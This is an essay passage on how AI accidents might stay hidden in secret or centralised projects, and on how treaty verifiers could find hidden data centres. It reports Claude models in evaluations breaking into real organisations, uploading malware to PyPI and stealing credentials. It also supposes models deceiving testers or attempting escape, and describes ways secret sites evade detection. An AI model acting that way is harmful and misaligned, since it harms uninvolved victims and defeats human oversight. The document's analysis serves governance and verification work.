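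Many victims of AI accidents may not notice them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 of its own test runs in July. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions.

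In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems ran the program in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security system removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans programs like this one for malware, and Claude stole the company's passwords and used them to get further into its network. Anthropic found out only by reading its own logs.

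Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, about seven months after it happened. It had started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its accident, and OpenAI had identified its own role after Hugging Face published. One alert victim therefore helped expose several accidents that other victims may never have noticed. A secret government project could search its logs just as thoroughly, but outsiders would not know whether it had looked or what it had found.

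### Witnesses, copies and speed

Large projects are harder to keep secret because more people can talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people, such as those who built and maintained the data centres. But most contributors would never see an alarming test result. The technical teams working directly with the models would learn of a danger first, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out.

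Suppose each person who knows about an accident has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that it comes out within a year is 63 per cent. If only 20 know, the chance is about 2 per cent, the rate that gave an average delay of 50 years in the earlier example.

Automation could further reduce the number of witnesses, but Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still lead the project, maintain the buildings and oversee the models. They also suggest training automated engineers to report violations, but acknowledge that a project could remove that behaviour.

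The dangers of an AI model are harder to keep secret than an accident like the Kyshtym explosion, because the model can be copied. Someone who steals its weights can run it and discover what it does. Lohn (2026) observed in testimony to a US congressional commission on China that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it can do, because it can't get access to test it. Withholding a model may therefore give a rival more reason to steal it.

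But spies report to governments, which may keep what they learn secret, as the CIA did with Kyshtym. A government that published a warning based on a stolen model would also admit the theft. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed bomb designs to Moscow while the American public knew nothing. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage.

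The biggest difference from the older cases may be how quickly AI advances. RAND reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. The fault in Chernobyl's control rods took about 18 months to become public. At RAND's rate, the computing power needed to match a given model would fall by almost four-fifths in that time, so many more groups could build one like it.

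Even the seven months it took Anthropic to find its fourth incident was a long time by this standard. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Anthropic had already built Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A delay that would be short for a reactor accident can be long enough for an AI developer to move on from the model involved to newer ones.

### Looking for hidden projects

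Researchers who design international AI agreements have proposed several ways to find secret projects, the most obvious being satellite imagery. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as an independent check on what is being built.

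Small sites are much harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

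These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Better training methods will also make small sites more useful. If the halving that RAND describes continued, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in about 27 months. A project trying to stay ahead of others would still want far more chips, so this matters most for states that want to secretly build a model of today's standard.

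Electricity records can help identify AI data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put a data centre with 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that maintaining it would be extremely difficult. It would be easiest to detect during construction, when the state would need a ship to lay the power cable and one of the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels. An underground site would be easier to maintain and to hide during construction, but it might be easier to detect once built.

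Chips can be tracked whatever the size of the building that houses them. A handful of companies make almost all advanced AI chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programmes have probably bought theirs through channels that investigators could trace. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, cites an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million, so the 1.5 per cent they missed would be about 300,000 chips, enough for a large secret project.

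That estimate assumes that both governments cooperate. Without cooperation, smugglers have got large numbers of chips past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

Inspectors can check suspicious sites only if they know where to look. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed others. Each government involved abandoned its weapons programme, or other countries discovered the programme, before it produced a weapon. Later inspection systems have no known major failures, but this record has the same bias as the list of accidents, because it leaves out undiscovered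 violations.

That leaves human sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human spies more important by flooding other sources with disinformation. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but spies and whistleblowers, unlike satellites, can report what happened inside the building.

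### A known project can still hide an accident

Most of these methods are meant to find a project or check its size, and would be much less useful for learning that it had gone wrong. American analysts recognised the signs of an emergency in their satellite images of Sverdlovsk only when they looked again after newspaper reports. A data centre where a model has just deceived its testers would look the same from space as it did the day before. A drop in the site's power use could mean that managers had shut down the computers in alarm, but it could also mean routine maintenance.

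Inspectors inside the data centre could learn more, but under the proposals they would mostly check whether a project is obeying limits on its computing power or training. A model could try to escape during a training run that stayed within those limits. Baker and colleagues would also restrict interviews and whistleblowing to a narrow set of agreed questions, so that states would not have to reveal other secrets. Whistleblowers would report to the inspectors, not to the public.

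Governments could add serious accidents and alarming test results to the agreed questions. They would also have to agree on what the inspectors could publish. Otherwise a warning might reach a foreign government without reaching anyone who could discuss it openly.

### Does the comparison mislead?

The best argument against applying this record to AI is that when one developer's model has a dangerous ability, other developers' models are likely to acquire it soon. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption, and within a few months four American companies admitted break-ins by their models. Hiding one accident may therefore delay a warning only until someone else has a similar accident, or until outsiders find the same behaviour in a model with open weights.

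AI accidents may also be more frequent than reactor accidents. If a project has ten a year, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving a trace that outsiders notice, there is a 65 per cent chance that outsiders notice at least one within the year. On this view, lags of several decades are specific to rare accidents at isolated sites, and AI companies' disclosures in 2026 are a better guide to how AI accidents would become public.

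This is a good reason not to expect a 30-year silence about AI in general. But a second discovery helps the public only if the people who make it are free to talk. Before the Chernobyl accident, engineers at two plants had found the fault in the control rods, but the operators never learned of the danger because both discoveries stayed inside the same Soviet system.

Rival companies in several countries now build frontier models, and most of the disclosures in 2026 came from companies that could decide for themselves what to publish. A centralised American project would put the country's leading researchers under one set of secrecy rules, and its managers would have much the same reasons as reactor managers to play down bad news. Foreign developers might eventually find a danger the project had concealed, but if they were six months behind, the public would probably hear about it at least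 six months late. By then, the project might have built a more dangerous model.
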